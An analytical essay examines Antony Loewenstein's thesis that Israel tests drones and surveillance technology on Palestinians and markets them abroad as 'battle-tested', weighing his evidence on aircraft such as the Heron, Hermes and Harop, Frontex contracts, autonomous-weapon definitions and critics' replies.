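# Antony Loewenstein on Israeli drone exports and the "battle-tested" sales pitch

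## The book, the companies and the aircraft

Antony Loewenstein is an Australian-German journalist who argues that Israel uses the occupied Palestinian territories to develop, test and advertise security technology, which Israeli companies then sell to governments around the world. His argument, called the laboratory thesis here, covers spyware and surveillance as well as weapons, and several of its main examples are drones. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, flown remotely or by software. Drones carry cameras and other sensors, and some also carry weapons.

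Israeli makers advertise many of these aircraft as "combat-proven" or "battle-tested", claiming that they have been used in real fighting. There is no agreed standard for either term, and nobody certifies the claim. Much of the dispute over Loewenstein's work is about whether a combat record wins orders and how automated the weapons sold this way are.

### Loewenstein and his sources

Loewenstein's grandparents fled Germany and Austria as Jewish refugees in 1939, and he grew up in Australia in what he describes as a liberal Zionist home. He still believed in two states when he started reporting from Israel and Palestine in the early 2000s. His views had changed by the end of his time living in East Jerusalem, where he was based from 2016 to 2020. Patrick Strickland's (2023) Middle East Eye review, which shares the book's title, *The Palestine Laboratory*, quotes him as supporting "a one-state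 solution to the conflict where all its citizens can live equally". Loewenstein is open about his politics. They are a reason to separate what he documents from what he infers, though they don't affect whether a contract he cites exists.

*The Palestine Laboratory* came out in May 2023 and won the Walkley Book Award, an Australian journalism prize, that November. It starts with Israel's readiness to arm almost any government, moves on to the boom in security spending after 11 September 2001, and ends with phone spyware and social media. Loewenstein draws on his own reporting, personal testimony and published journalism, with endnotes. One thread follows Daniel Silberman, a Chilean Jew whose father disappeared under Augusto Pinochet, a dictator Israel armed. Such testimony is good evidence of what an arms sale meant to people living under the buyer, but the sales argument depends on why the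 buyer's officers picked an Israeli product, and testimony is much weaker evidence of that.

The Israeli director Yotam Feldman made this argument before Loewenstein did. His hour-long 2013 documentary, *The Lab*, argues that Israel's military industry profits by trying out weapons in the field and then marketing them as tested in combat. It won the prize for best debut at Tel Aviv's documentary festival that year.

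### Fifty years of Israeli drones

The historian Tal Tovy (2024), in *Defending the Sky*, traces Israel's drones to Shabtai Brill, an Israeli intelligence officer who visited a model-aeroplane shop in the United States and thought the models could carry cameras. Test flights over Egyptian and Jordanian outposts began in 1969. The first documented operational use came in 1971, with Firebee drones that Israel had bought from an American maker because Egyptian missiles were shooting down its jets.

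Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing its own drone in 1974, and the Scout entered service in 1979. Tovy gives three motives for building drones in Israel: fear of an American embargo, lower cost, and a foothold in the world arms market. Exports were therefore part of the plan before any Israeli-built drone had flown a mission.

Israeli drones made their reputation in Lebanon. In the months before June 1982, Scouts and a rival model, the Mastiff, watched Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in the Beqaa Valley and recorded their radar signals. When the attack came, decoy drones imitated fighter jets and Syrian crews fired at them, which gave away the crews' positions to Israeli pilots with radar-seeking missiles. Other drones checked the damage so that pilots didn't strike destroyed targets again. Syria lost about 30 batteries in three days. In 1986 the United States put into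 service the Pioneer, which IAI and an American company had developed from the Scout and the Mastiff. Tovy treats the purchase as proof that the Israeli designs worked. If combat helped to sell the Pioneer, it was combat against a state's air defences and had little to do with controlling an occupied population.

The move from surveillance to strikes is much harder to date. In 1992 a Scout drone followed the convoy of Abbas al-Musawi, the leader of Hezbollah, but helicopters fired the missiles. Tovy dates the first credible press report of an Israeli drone strike to 2004, after eyewitnesses described attacks on Hamas and Islamic Jihad members in the Gaza Strip. Readers can check that date against the press report. J-Wire's *Now it's official*, from July 2022, reports that Israel had had drones with attack capabilities in service for about three decades, which would mean it had them well before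 the American strikes in Afghanistan in 2001. Tovy also attributes the 2012 killing of Ahmed Jabari, the acting commander of Hamas's forces, to a Hermes 450 drone.

The dates are uncertain because Israel kept the subject secret. Journalists working in Israel must submit reports on security matters to the military censor, a unit of the army's Intelligence Corps, which can alter or ban them. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026), the censor banned more than 1,600 of the roughly 20,000 items it received in 2024 and cut parts of another 6,000. Until 2022 it forbade any report that Israel used armed drones. Foreign newspapers wrote about them anyway, while official statements in Israel attributed strikes to an "aircraft".

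The ban ended in July 2022. The censor announced that there was "no impediment" to reporting the army's use of armed drones, though specific operations and technical details would still need clearance, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel military admits it uses armed drones*. In the Middle East Forum's *Why Israel Waited until Now to Reveal Armed Drones*, Seth Frantzman, an analyst who thinks critics hold Israel to a double standard, argues that ambiguity had once been useful for two reasons. Israel's operations in Gaza drew close scrutiny, and an informal agreement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles also restricted sales of armed drones. Silence began to look outdated, he argues, after Turkey and China started selling armed drones and Turkey boasted about its strikes. This is Frantzman's interpretation, not an official account, but even though he has no sympathy for the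 laboratory thesis, he treats publicity about strikes as something a drone exporter might want.

Officers soon used the new freedom. In August 2022, after three days of fighting in Gaza, they told reporters that drones had flown about 100 sorties and more than 2,000 hours. i24NEWS repeated their praise in the headline *Israel's armed drones allowed for 'surgical' precision in Gaza*. Strickland, citing the newspaper Haaretz, replies that strikes described this way killed at least 17 Palestinian civilians.

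The secrecy makes the marketing hard to interpret. In *Hermes 450* (2012), a brochure from the year of Jabari's death, Elbit Systems calls the aircraft "combat proven", cites over 300,000 flight hours and lists cameras, radar and eavesdropping equipment, but no weapons. A reader relying on the brochure alone would conclude that the Hermes 450 was used only for surveillance. The absence of weapons from a sales document of those years is therefore not evidence that an aircraft was unarmed, and "combat proven" may refer to strikes, surveillance or both.

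The same gap is a problem for Loewenstein. The World Peace Foundation's *Drones in the Formation, Development, and Militarization of Israel*, an essay that broadly agrees with him, notes that Israel restricted how openly drone makers could advertise. For most of two decades, the makers could not print the record that supposedly sold these aircraft. Salespeople and officers may well have described it to foreign delegations in private, but such briefings leave little for a researcher to find.

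### Two companies, five aircraft

IAI is owned by the Israeli state and is the country's largest aerospace and defence company. Elbit Systems is a private company based in Haifa that supplies more than 85% of Israel's drone fleet, according to the World Peace Foundation. Despite the difference in ownership, the Defence Ministry oversees both companies' foreign deals.

The Heron is IAI's long-range surveillance drone. In its brochure *Heron* (2026), IAI says the aircraft can fly for up to 45 hours, carries a payload of up to 470 kg and has more than 22 customers, and calls it "combat proven". The equipment on offer consists of sensors: cameras, radar and receivers that pick up radio traffic. A bigger version, the Heron TP, flies for more than 30 hours and above 45,000 feet, according to IAI's *Heron TP* (2026).

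The larger Heron, the Heron TP, can carry weapons. Tovy, who calls it the Heron 2, says it can carry missiles, and in April 2022 a German parliamentary committee approved money to arm Germany's own Heron TPs. It is less clear whether the standard Heron can carry weapons. Lebanese sources claimed that it fired missiles in the 2006 war, which Israel neither confirmed nor denied. In JNS's *Armed UAVs to continue to play essential role in Israeli military operations*, Yaakov Lappin includes it among the aircraft that Israel could use for strikes, but Tovy leaves it off his list of missile carriers.

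There is no such doubt about the Hermes 450, a smaller Elbit drone that weighs 550 kg at take-off and can fly for 17 hours. Arie Egozi writes in *Israel*, an article on the squadron that flies it over Gaza, that it is armed with several kinds of munition, the details of which remained classified even after 2022. A Hermes 450 fired three missiles at a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in April 2024 and killed seven of the charity's workers, according to Israeli press reports collected by DIMSE, a database of Israeli military exports. Elbit's page for the drone, *Hermes 450*, describes it as the Israeli army's main platform "in counter-terror operations" and does not mention missiles.

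Elbit was a little bolder in marketing the Hermes 900, a larger drone that flies for up to 36 hours with as much as 350 kg on board. Elbit Systems' *Hermes 900* (2016) uses the slogan "Sharp senses, lethal bite" and mentions hard points, the fittings from which an aircraft can hang equipment or weapons. Elbit named no weapon, but it hinted at them while the censor's ban still had six years to run. Tovy lists the Hermes 900 among the drones that can launch missiles.

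The Harop and the SkyStriker are loitering munitions, drones that are themselves weapons. They circle while they look for a target and destroy themselves by striking it. The press often calls them suicide drones.

IAI's Harop grew out of the Harpy, a munition that homes in on radar signals. According to FlightGlobal, the Harop added a camera that lets an operator choose targets during flight, and it carries a 23 kg warhead. In *HAROP* (2025), IAI lists an endurance of nine hours and advertises "unmatched mission success in combat". Tovy found no information on Israeli use of the Harop up to 2014, but he documents Azerbaijan's use of it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. At least part of the Harop's public combat record therefore comes from a customer's war, not from Gaza or the West Bank.

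Elbit's SkyStriker is a small, quiet electric drone for troops who want to hit targets beyond their line of sight. According to Elbit Systems' *SkyStriker* (2025), it covers 20 km in ten minutes and can then circle for two hours with a 5 kg warhead, or one hour with a 10 kg warhead.

### From remote control to autonomous weapon

Elbit calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says it strikes "operator-designated targets". Both can be true, because "autonomous" may describe how a machine flies or how it chooses what to hit. A hypothetical mission illustrates the difference. An army is searching a wide stretch of farmland for a truck carrying a rocket launcher, and farmers there drive trucks of about the same size.

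A remotely piloted drone relies on people to find targets. The crew sends the aircraft along the roads, watches the video, notices a truck with an odd shape under a tarpaulin, argues about what it is, asks for permission and fires. Software holds the height and keeps the camera steady, and it may do much more of the flying. The Heron takes off and lands by itself, and Elbit promises that the Hermes 450 needs "no piloting skills". This software does not choose the target. JNS reports that Israeli drone operators must go through the same target clearance as fighter pilots.

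Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data. The program examines every frame of video and labels what it finds as a car, tractor, truck or possible launcher. An analyst looks at each possible launcher, checks whether anyone is standing nearby, and approves or refuses the strike. A person still decides whether to attack, but works from a list drawn up by software that has done the searching and first sorting. If the program misses a launcher, probably nobody sees it. If it labels a farm truck as a launcher, the analyst is the only safeguard, and their reliability depends on how much time they have and how far experience has taught them to trust the label.

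Once an analyst approves a target, such as a truck, a munition may lock on to it and steer itself down. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, does not count a munition as an autonomous weapon for doing this. Its definition excludes navigation, locking on to a target that someone has already defined, and software that only advises a human. As Elbit describes it, the SkyStriker is therefore not an autonomous weapon under this definition.

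Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander sets an area, a time limit and a target profile, perhaps a certain shape and heat pattern. The munition circles, compares what its sensors detect with the profile, and dives on a match. A person decides to launch it, but nobody identifies the particular truck it hits as the launcher. The ICRC definition covers any weapon that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This includes landmines, because the definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. The American military's definition, which Sari (2026) quotes, is nearly the same.

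Governments have been negotiating their own wording at the United Nations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by a group of government experts, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a human set the target's parameters, so the commander's profile in the example would not change the classification. The draft is not law. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a further round of talks in November 2026 left open whether any future rules would be binding.

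The Harop is hard to classify because IAI describes human control over it in two different ways. IAI writes that it can search an area "without prior intelligence", locate and identify targets and plan its own attack, while a remote human supervises the mission and may abort it. Elsewhere, the same brochure promises a "man-in-the-loop attack". The Harop belongs with target recognition under human approval if it waits for a person to approve the attack, but it looks like an autonomous weapon under supervision if it attacks unless a person stops it. Supervised weapons still count as autonomous; the ICRC observes that operators who can intervene already supervise almost all the autonomous weapons in use.

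IAI offers another munition in the family, the Mini Harpy, with "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option".

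## Loewenstein's argument: from occupation to sales pitch

Loewenstein, whose argument is about occupation rather than war in general, defines "battle-tested" more narrowly than the manufacturers do. In an interview about the book, he said it means "used in Palestine, over Palestine, or on Palestinians" (Strickland 2023, *In Conversation*). The Harop's record in Azerbaijan's wars would not count under this definition.

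Loewenstein argues that because Israel controls millions of Palestinians, its forces constantly use surveillance equipment and weapons. This use shows the makers what to improve and gives their salespeople something to advertise. In his account, the Israeli government licenses the exports and gets diplomatic support from the customers, who get both the equipment and a method of controlling people they consider a threat. Leiden University's *Book Review* quotes him describing the equipment as "conveniently tested on occupied Palestinians, then marketed as 'battle-tested'".

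### Use, improvement and advertising

Israel's constant use of drones over Gaza is well documented. Loewenstein reported from Gaza over about fifteen years, and other researchers recorded armed drones there. *Elbit Systems* (2013), a note by CAAT, a British group that campaigns against the arms trade, quotes a 2009 Human Rights Watch report that names the Hermes and the Heron as Israel's primary armed drones. This is also some evidence that Israel has armed the standard Heron. *The Palestine Laboratory and Gaza* (Loewenstein, 2023), an excerpt from the book with a new introduction, describes a territory under constant drone surveillance, behind a 65-kilometre barrier that cost $1.11 billion.

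Loewenstein has much less evidence that use improves the product. His two-part Al Jazeera film, *The Palestine Laboratory: How Israel Tests Military Tech on Palestinians* (2025), traces how people and research move from the army into the arms companies. Lessons from Gaza could reach engineers that way, and some probably do. But in interviews he gives examples of drones that flew over Gaza, not of cameras or software that a company changed afterwards. He uses "tested" both for trials that engineers learn from and for a history of use alone.

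The advertising is easier to establish. In an article that 1619 Education carries, a journalist asks Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli brigadier general, whether arms companies win foreign business by pointing out that they tested their products on Palestinians. "Of course," Brom replies. "Why not?" At an event in December 2025, companies were still pitching weapons to dozens of European and Asian countries by highlighting the weapons' role in Gaza. Middle East Eye's *Israel Uses Video from Gaza Genocide to Market Arms* (2025) reports that Israel's Defence Ministry helped to sponsor the event.

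The book's most disturbing example is harder to confirm. According to Leiden University, Loewenstein describes on page 22 how Elbit promoted a new drone with footage of air strikes in Gaza and the West Bank. The strike in the footage turned out to have killed Palestinian civilians, including children. Russek (2023), in *Israel Arms the World's Autocrats*, traces that finding to Andrew Feinstein, a former South African MP who researches the arms trade. Feinstein said, "No other arms-producing country would dare show actual footage like that."

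The story is in the book, but it depends on one man's account. When The Real News interviewed Feinstein in 2018 about how Israel markets weapons, he made the same general argument but did not mention the film. He may well be right about what he saw, but checking it would require the film, or at least the date and place of the strike. If Elbit showed the film before July 2022, it was showing foreign buyers something that the censor would not let an Israeli newspaper report.

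Loewenstein infers from the advertising that a record in Palestine wins orders. Companies presumably wouldn't mention Gaza if they thought it put customers off. But the "battle-tested" slogan appears on almost every product, so its use doesn't show which contracts depended on it.

Loewenstein draws a similar inference about military secrecy in *The Palestine Laboratory: Exporting Occupation Technology* (2025), an interview with the American journalist Chris Hedges. Meron Rapoport, one of the Israeli journalists who revealed that the army used artificial intelligence to choose targets in Gaza, suspected that the censor had approved the story because the army wanted foreign buyers to see it. Loewenstein presents this guess about officials' motives as Rapoport's opinion.

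### What Israel and its customers get

The Conversation's *The Harvard of anti-terrorism*, a review of the book, reports that the Defence Ministry oversees all foreign sales and that the government has approved every defence deal it has considered since 2007. Eli Pinko, a former head of the ministry's export control agency, explained the reasoning in 2021, in a remark quoted by Russek: "It's either the civil rights in some country or Israel's right to exist."

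Loewenstein is inconsistent about how much control the government has over arms sales. Commenting on a scandal over Israeli-designed loitering munitions that went to China, he called the defence industry "largely unregulated" and said it had gone rogue. Yet the rest of his argument needs a government that controls sales closely enough to trade them for favours. Perhaps he means that licensing officials refuse almost nothing, which is different from the industry being unregulated.

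His evidence for the favours comes mostly from spyware. In a late 2023 interview with Hedges on The Real News, he says that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, would visit a country such as Hungary or India, and that six to twelve months later its government would be using Pegasus, an Israeli program for hacking phones. He adds in the 2025 interview that India and Mexico then changed how they voted on Israel at the United Nations. The timing fits a bargain, but it also fits a general improvement in relations, in which a government's change in attitude towards Israel led to both the trade and the votes. Loewenstein himself says that weapons were not the only thing that drew India's government to Israel.

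None of this is about drones, and a customer can always start criticising Israel. Hedges mentions that Israel stopped all defence sales to Colombia after President Gustavo Petro refused to condemn the attack of 7 October 2023 as terrorism. Clearly, Israel was willing to use exports as leverage, and being a customer had not kept Petro quiet.

Loewenstein's claim that buyers acquire a method of control along with the drone is the most ambitious part of his thesis and the most dependent on inference. He told Hedges in 2025 that Israel demonstrates both weapons and "how to get away with it", and that it "sells that concept". In Truthout's *Israel's Tools of Occupation Are Tested on Palestine and Exported Globally* he describes the export as "the idea that you can export occupation". A contract can prove that a police force bought a drone, but to show that the force also acquired a method of control,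 he would need training courses, manuals, or statements from officials that they are copying Israel. He has some statements of that kind for India, but for Europe he relies mainly on what the drones do there.

### Frontex's drones over the Mediterranean

Accounts differ widely on how much Frontex, the European Union's border and coast guard agency, paid for Israeli drones. Right Now's review of *The Palestine Laboratory* gives the book's figure as US$91 million. The Irish Times' *Israeli drones an essential part of EU's attempt to stop refugees* (2024) repeats The Guardian's figure of €100 million. New Lines Magazine's *The Israeli Drones Guarding Fortress Europe* gives $1.28 billion for a deal that Frontex and the EU's maritime safety agency signed jointly.

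The official award notice, Frontex's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2020), puts the total at €50 million, which matches neither the book's figure nor the one in New Lines. Frontex concluded two contracts on 1 October 2020, with Airbus ranked first and Elbit second, and listed each at €50 million. These figures are consistent only if the two contractors shared a €50 million ceiling. Middle East Eye's *No rescue from above* added the contracts together, which explains the €100 million. It also identifies the aircraft as IAI's Heron, under the Airbus contract, and Elbit's Hermes 900.

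Loewenstein told The Real News that the EU "is buying Israeli drones", but Frontex hired a drone service. According to Statewatch's *Frontex awards €50 million in border surveillance drone contracts*, the agency expected to order 2,000 to 3,000 flight hours a year for two years, with an option for two more. Loewenstein also overstates when he says the drones watch the sea "24/7", since 3,000 hours is about a third of a year. The Irish Times found that a Heron flew on five days of one week in 2024. Airbus (2024) announced that it would fly the Heron for Frontex for another four years from early 2025, with IAI as subcontractor.

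These drones are unarmed, as Loewenstein says. For Frontex, the Heron carries cameras, thermal sensors, a maritime radar and a receiver for ships' identification signals. It sends its data to Frontex in Warsaw and to control centres in the host countries.

Loewenstein told Strickland that European agencies find it "very appealing" that Israel has used the drones in Palestine, but he offered no official or tender document in support. Frontex gave the technical offer 60% of the marks and the price 40%. Airbus (2020) credited the award to several successful trials of maritime surveillance. In *European Border and Coast Guard Agency selects Airbus and IAI*, Diaz quotes IAI's Moshe Levy, who was pleased to have proof that the Heron could fly in civilian airspace and hoped for more civilian customers. Companies have good reason not to mention Gaza when they sell to a European civilian agency, and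 years of military flying may have got the Heron into the trials. Still, the public evidence points to the trials and the price as the reasons for this award.

Loewenstein's most serious charge is that the EU has made "a clear decision to let people drown" while using Israeli drones for surveillance. Part of this is well supported. CeSI's *Once migrants on Mediterranean were saved by naval patrols*, a copy of a 2019 newspaper report, describes how Operation Sophia, the EU's main naval mission in the area, withdrew its ships from the waters where most migrant boats had sunk. Those ships had a legal duty to help any vessel in distress, and a drone can't pull anyone out of the water. In ffm-online's *Border agency Frontex accused by campaigners and MEPs of evading its responsibilities*, Wim Zwijnenburg of the Dutch peace organisation PAX likewise complained that Europe had plenty of "eyes in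 the sky" but no "hands on the sea".

It is also fairly clear that Frontex's pictures help Libya's coast guard intercept boats. Human Rights Watch (2022) obtained documents through freedom of information requests and compared flight tracks with interceptions at sea. On 30 July 2021, Frontex's database recorded five interceptions that its aerial surveillance had made possible, and the drone had apparently spotted at least three of those boats. The coast guard takes the people it intercepts back to Libya, where, according to Loewenstein, there are slave auctions. That is a serious charge against the policy, but it is different from the charge that people are left to drown.

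Frontex replied to Human Rights Watch that surveillance helps save lives and that it must alert every coastal authority, including Libya's, when it sees a boat in distress. Frontex sends a mayday to all ships in the area only when people are at imminent risk of dying. Until an operator decides that an overcrowded boat has reached that point, a merchant or charity ship nearby may hear nothing.

New Lines points out that Frontex's drone hours more than doubled in 2024 and that over 2,400 people still died in the Mediterranean. These figures don't show what the drones contributed, because deaths also depend on how many people cross, which boats and routes they use, and how many rescue ships are out. Operation Sophia's ships had left a year and a half before Frontex signed the 2020 contracts, so governments could have withdrawn them without these particular drones. An analyst quoted in The Conversation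 says the technology gives Frontex "the option to let refugees drown", and that seems right. Loewenstein's stronger claim, that the EU decided to use the option, is an inference about intent. He says officials don't admit it, and he has no document in which they do.

### Greece, the American border and Kashmir

Greece has its own Herons. New Lines reports that a 2018 memorandum provided for Greece to lease seven for $40 million, that the lease took effect in 2020, and that Greece later bought the drones. The magazine's Frontex figure is a reason to check these sums against the Greek contract before relying on them. The magazine also says that IAI sells Herons without missiles and that surveillance is one of their main attractions.

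One of the Greek drones flew over the Madleen, a boat carrying twelve activists and aid towards Gaza, on the night of 3 June 2025, about 80 nautical miles off Crete. Israeli forces intercepted the boat six days later. Loewenstein told New Lines that the drone's information "would have been relayed straight to the Israelis". He cites no document, message or official, and "would have been" suggests he deduced it from how closely the two governments cooperate. Greece may have shared the pictures, but the activists were posting videos of their voyage on social media and Israel had other ways to follow them, so the interception is not evidence of a Greek tip-off.

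The US Border Patrol tried out the Hermes 450 along the Mexican border in 2004. Tovy dates the first credible press report of an Israeli drone strike to the same year, which makes it harder to argue that the Americans wanted a drone with a record of killing. They could have valued the aircraft's surveillance record over Gaza, which would be enough to support the laboratory thesis, but the date alone doesn't show that they did.

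Loewenstein's better American example is a surveillance tower rather than a drone. Elbit has put up dozens of these towers along the Mexican border, often, he says, on Native American land without full consent. He told Strickland that the United States wanted them because Elbit had built similar ones in the West Bank and around Gaza. He doesn't prove the motive here either, but the company, the product and the purpose are much the same in both places, and a buyer could sensibly treat the earlier towers as a trial of the later ones.

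Kashmir, a Muslim-majority region that India and Pakistan both claim, comes closest to the sale of a method. According to Right Now's review, India has used Israeli-made drones to watch the population there. Loewenstein adds that senior Indian officials openly admire how Israel settles Jews in the West Bank and want to do something similar with Hindus in Kashmir. Such statements would be evidence that India is imitating Israel, but not that it got the idea from buying drones. Loewenstein told Strickland that he doesn't hold Israel responsible for everything India does. The film, as Hedges describes it, also has a scene in which drones fire tear gas at protesting Sikh farmers. Hedges calls the drones Israeli but doesn't name a model or maker.

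### His argument since October 2023

The book came out five months before Hamas attacked Israel. In his introduction to the excerpt that December, Loewenstein calls the people of Gaza "guinea-pigs" and argues that Israel fell victim to "technical hubris", the belief that expensive technology would keep it safe. He says that sales rose even though the serious failure of the Gaza fence might have been expected to drive customers away.

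Loewenstein also began to describe the war itself as a trial, telling the American programme Democracy Now! in November 2023 that Israel was "live-testing" weapons on Gaza for possible foreign sales. Russek thinks he probably meant Iron Sting, a guided mortar bomb that Elbit makes. "Testing" describes the first use of a new munition better than another flight by a Heron that has been in service for years, but first use doesn't show that Israel fought in order to test the weapon.

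In 2025, Loewenstein wrote in Middle East Eye's *Israel's arms industry thrives on genocide and the world keeps buying* that it is "an exaggeration" to argue that occupation and war crimes exist solely to boost arms sales. He insists only that the money significantly strengthens Israel's finances. This concession makes his thesis more plausible, because Israel has obvious reasons unrelated to exports for wanting land and security. It also leaves him with more to prove about the economics. Chatham House's *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians* (2023) summarises his book as saying that technology lets Israel deepen its control of Palestinians "at a profit". Export revenue alone can't establish a profit, because costs have to be subtracted.

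In the 2025 Middle East Eye article, he also gives his own estimate that at least 140 countries have bought Israeli arms or surveillance tools over recent decades, compared with "over 130" in his 2023 writing. Because the figure covers everything from rifles to phone-hacking software, and presumably counts a country that bought once in the 1990s the same as a major buyer like India, it gives little indication of how many governments fly Israeli drones.

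He calls the arms industry Israel's "insurance policy", meaning that governments which depend on its products will hesitate to punish it. In the film he says that plenty of countries sell weapons, but Israel is distinctive in combining weapons, surveillance technology and architecture into "a comprehensive system for controlling 'difficult' populations". The Frontex contracts fit this description poorly, since Frontex hired flight hours from a German subsidiary of Airbus and runs the operation itself. The American towers and the drones over Kashmir fit it better.

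Loewenstein wants states to stop buying Israeli weapons. He also supports the Hague Group, a group of governments that urges countries to stop selling weapons to Israel, and says rejecting "automated killing machines" is the least a civilised country can do. He told Hedges in November 2025 that Spain had cancelled about $1 billion of contracts over the war in Gaza, which he calls genocide, and that this was the first time he could remember the Israeli industry worrying about its growth. Spain is good evidence that customers have power over the sellers. It also counts against the idea that arms sales protect Israel from its customers' criticism, because Spain criticised Israel despite the contracts.

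## The sellers' and scholars' replies, and what the export figures show

Israel's Defence Ministry denies using battlefields as testing grounds and says it uses its weapons to defend the country and its people, according to *Demand soars for Israel's battle-tested weapons tech despite global criticism* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Arab News. Hamas killed some 1,200 people on 7 October 2023, and Hezbollah, Iran and the Houthis in Yemen have all fired on Israel since. Israel's army would want drones against these enemies even if no foreign government ever bought one, and the drones would acquire a combat record anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that Israel fights in order to sell weapons, but Loewenstein doesn't go that far, and the threat of Iranian missiles doesn't explain why Israel uses drones over the West Bank.

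Sellers also argue that combat exposes faults that trials miss. A company can fly a drone over a test range for months without anyone trying to jam it. Amit Katz of Aeronautics, a drone maker that belongs to the state-owned arms company Rafael, gives GPS problems as an example in CTech's *You can buy from China, but you don't really know what's inside*. Vered Haimovich, Elbit's vice-president for drones, told CTech that the company had pushed its aircraft hard in several arenas during the fighting, found gaps and made many improvements in "very short cycles of development and production".

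Haimovich's account is better evidence that use improves the product than the examples Loewenstein gives in interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's denial. Israel can go to war for other reasons and still report faults to its suppliers, but a company that modifies its drones between battles is testing them in combat in the ordinary sense of the word. Haimovich doesn't name a particular fault or repair, though, and the lessons may have come from Lebanon as much as from Gaza.

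Buyers have their own reasons to care about combat use. Frantzman, the analyst who explained Israel's long silence about armed drones, told the Associated Press that most countries don't have time to develop their own systems and need ones that will work. That seems reasonable. A defence ministry can't compare two drones in combat before buying, so it looks at how they performed in other people's wars. But the seller chooses the footage and is unlikely to include strikes that missed or killed bystanders.

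### The Firefly clip

On 7 July 2025, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli arms ad highlights Gaza killing*, Rafael posted a film of about 15 seconds on social media. It shows a Spike Firefly, a small loitering munition that a single soldier controls, hovering over a ruined street in Gaza. A person walking there alone sees it and runs. The Firefly follows and explodes. According to the captions, it identifies the target, tracks it and "neutralises the threat". In the post, Rafael added "Tested. Trusted. Tactical."

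Middle East Eye's *Israeli weapons firm Rafael uses Gaza killing in marketing campaign* reports that an open-source analyst placed the footage in northern Gaza between June and December 2024. The person killed doesn't appear to be armed, and it is unclear whether they were a fighter. Nimer Sultany, who teaches public law at SOAS in London, called the killing an apparent war crime. Rafael did not answer Middle East Eye's questions. StratPost's *Israel's Rafael in controversy over video (again)* notes that the company later deleted the clip without explaining why.

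Anyone could watch this clip, unlike the Elbit film that Feinstein described. Ricciardi, in *What's the point of an advertising video for killer drones?*, argues that it was too grainy and uninformative for professionals, and that its real purpose was to intimidate the public. He is right that it lacks technical detail, but companies do show this kind of footage to professionals. At the December 2025 arms event in Tel Aviv, the head of the Israeli drone maker UVision showed foreign officials and others a recording of two attack drones flying into a building in Gaza. He said it was among "the clips that we were approved to share", according to Peled, in *Israel's Latest Military Tech*. Daniel Estrin of the American broadcaster NPR saw another company there demonstrate its drone controls with a recording of a flight over a Palestinian village in the West Bank, which fits even Loewenstein's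 narrow definition of "battle-tested".

Peled links Rafael's deletion of the clip to an angry reaction online. Rafael presumably decided the clip was doing it more harm than good with the public, but there is no evidence that the clip won or lost the company an order.

### Machold's objection

Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, agrees with Loewenstein that war sells weapons, though he is proud of this and Loewenstein condemns it. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025), Katz called the record total for 2024 "a direct result" of military and industrial successes in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran. A year later, in *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026), the ministry credited strong demand partly to "combat-proven performance", and Katz saw a "clear and unmistakable thread" between battlefield achievements and exports.

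Rhys Machold, who teaches international relations at the University of Glasgow, thinks critics should worry about that agreement. In *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (2018), the article that named the thesis, he accepts that it has produced powerful insights, but objects that critics who call Palestine a laboratory reinforce misleading ideas at the centre of Israel's self-image.

In *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (Jewish Currents, 2025), Machold describes a pattern in which Israel wins a war with Western weapons, presents the victory as its own ingenuity, and uses the reputation to get more Western weapons. In 1967 it destroyed Egypt's air force thanks mainly to French-supplied planes. American aid then rose from $360 million in 1968 to about $2.2 billion in 1973. Machold sees the same pattern in the recent wars, in which Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, with unguided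 American bombs, and its army depended on Microsoft's cloud service to store surveillance data on Palestinians. He argues that Israel is unusual in having the political backing to use such force for so long.

This argument works better for bombs than for drones. Israeli companies have designed their own drones since the 1970s, and the United States bought one model. But Machold notes that Israel's army has killed civilians in Gaza with cheap Chinese consumer drones, which is awkward for an industry that advertises its own as the best available.

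Machold and Loewenstein debated the thesis in Jewish Currents' *Debating the "Palestine Laboratory"* (2025). Machold singled out a weak example from the book, the rifles that Israel captured from Palestinian fighters in Lebanon in the 1980s and passed on to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He said the deal was ugly but had nothing to do with a laboratory. He also described the Arava, an Israeli aircraft so poor that its maker couldn't sell it to Israel's military and sold it in Central America instead. These criticisms are fair, because some Israeli exports were surplus or junk, and counting them as products of the occupation exaggerates the laboratory's role.

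Loewenstein conceded that there is a danger in "almost doing Israel's PR for it". But he said he had never meant only sophisticated technology, and repeated his claim that Israel also sells the idea of getting away with it. This protects his thesis from Machold's complaint about quality but makes it much harder to test, since drone sales figures can't confirm or refute the export of an idea.

Shir Hever, who writes about the economics of Israel's arms industry, shares Machold's worry. In Mondoweiss' *How AI can be used to legitimize Israeli Apartheid* (2023), he warned that activists who describe the damage done by Israeli weapons may end up repeating the propaganda that sells them. But he credits Loewenstein's book with discussing how companies create the hype.

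The claim that combat drives sales doesn't require the weapons to be good, because advertising can sell a mediocre product. Machold's own history supports part of the claim, since he thinks a reputation for military skill brought Israel money and arms. In the debate, he raised a stronger objection by asking where the laboratories of Germany, Italy and Spain are. Those countries are also among the ten largest arms exporters and, as he sees it, haven't fought a major war for a very long time.

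Loewenstein answered that not every country needs one. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) compared deliveries of major arms in 2021–25 with those in the previous five years. Israel's exports grew by 56% and Italy's by 157%. Rapid growth clearly doesn't require a war, though a war may still help Israeli companies.

### What happened to drone sales

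SIBAT, the Defence Ministry directorate that promotes arms exports, publishes the total value of contracts signed each year and each product category's share of it. Multiplying the total by the drone share gives a rough value for drone contracts, which for 2022 is 25% of $12.546 billion, or about $3.1 billion. The table gives estimates for the later years, calculated the same way, and adds the category for missiles, rockets and air defence.

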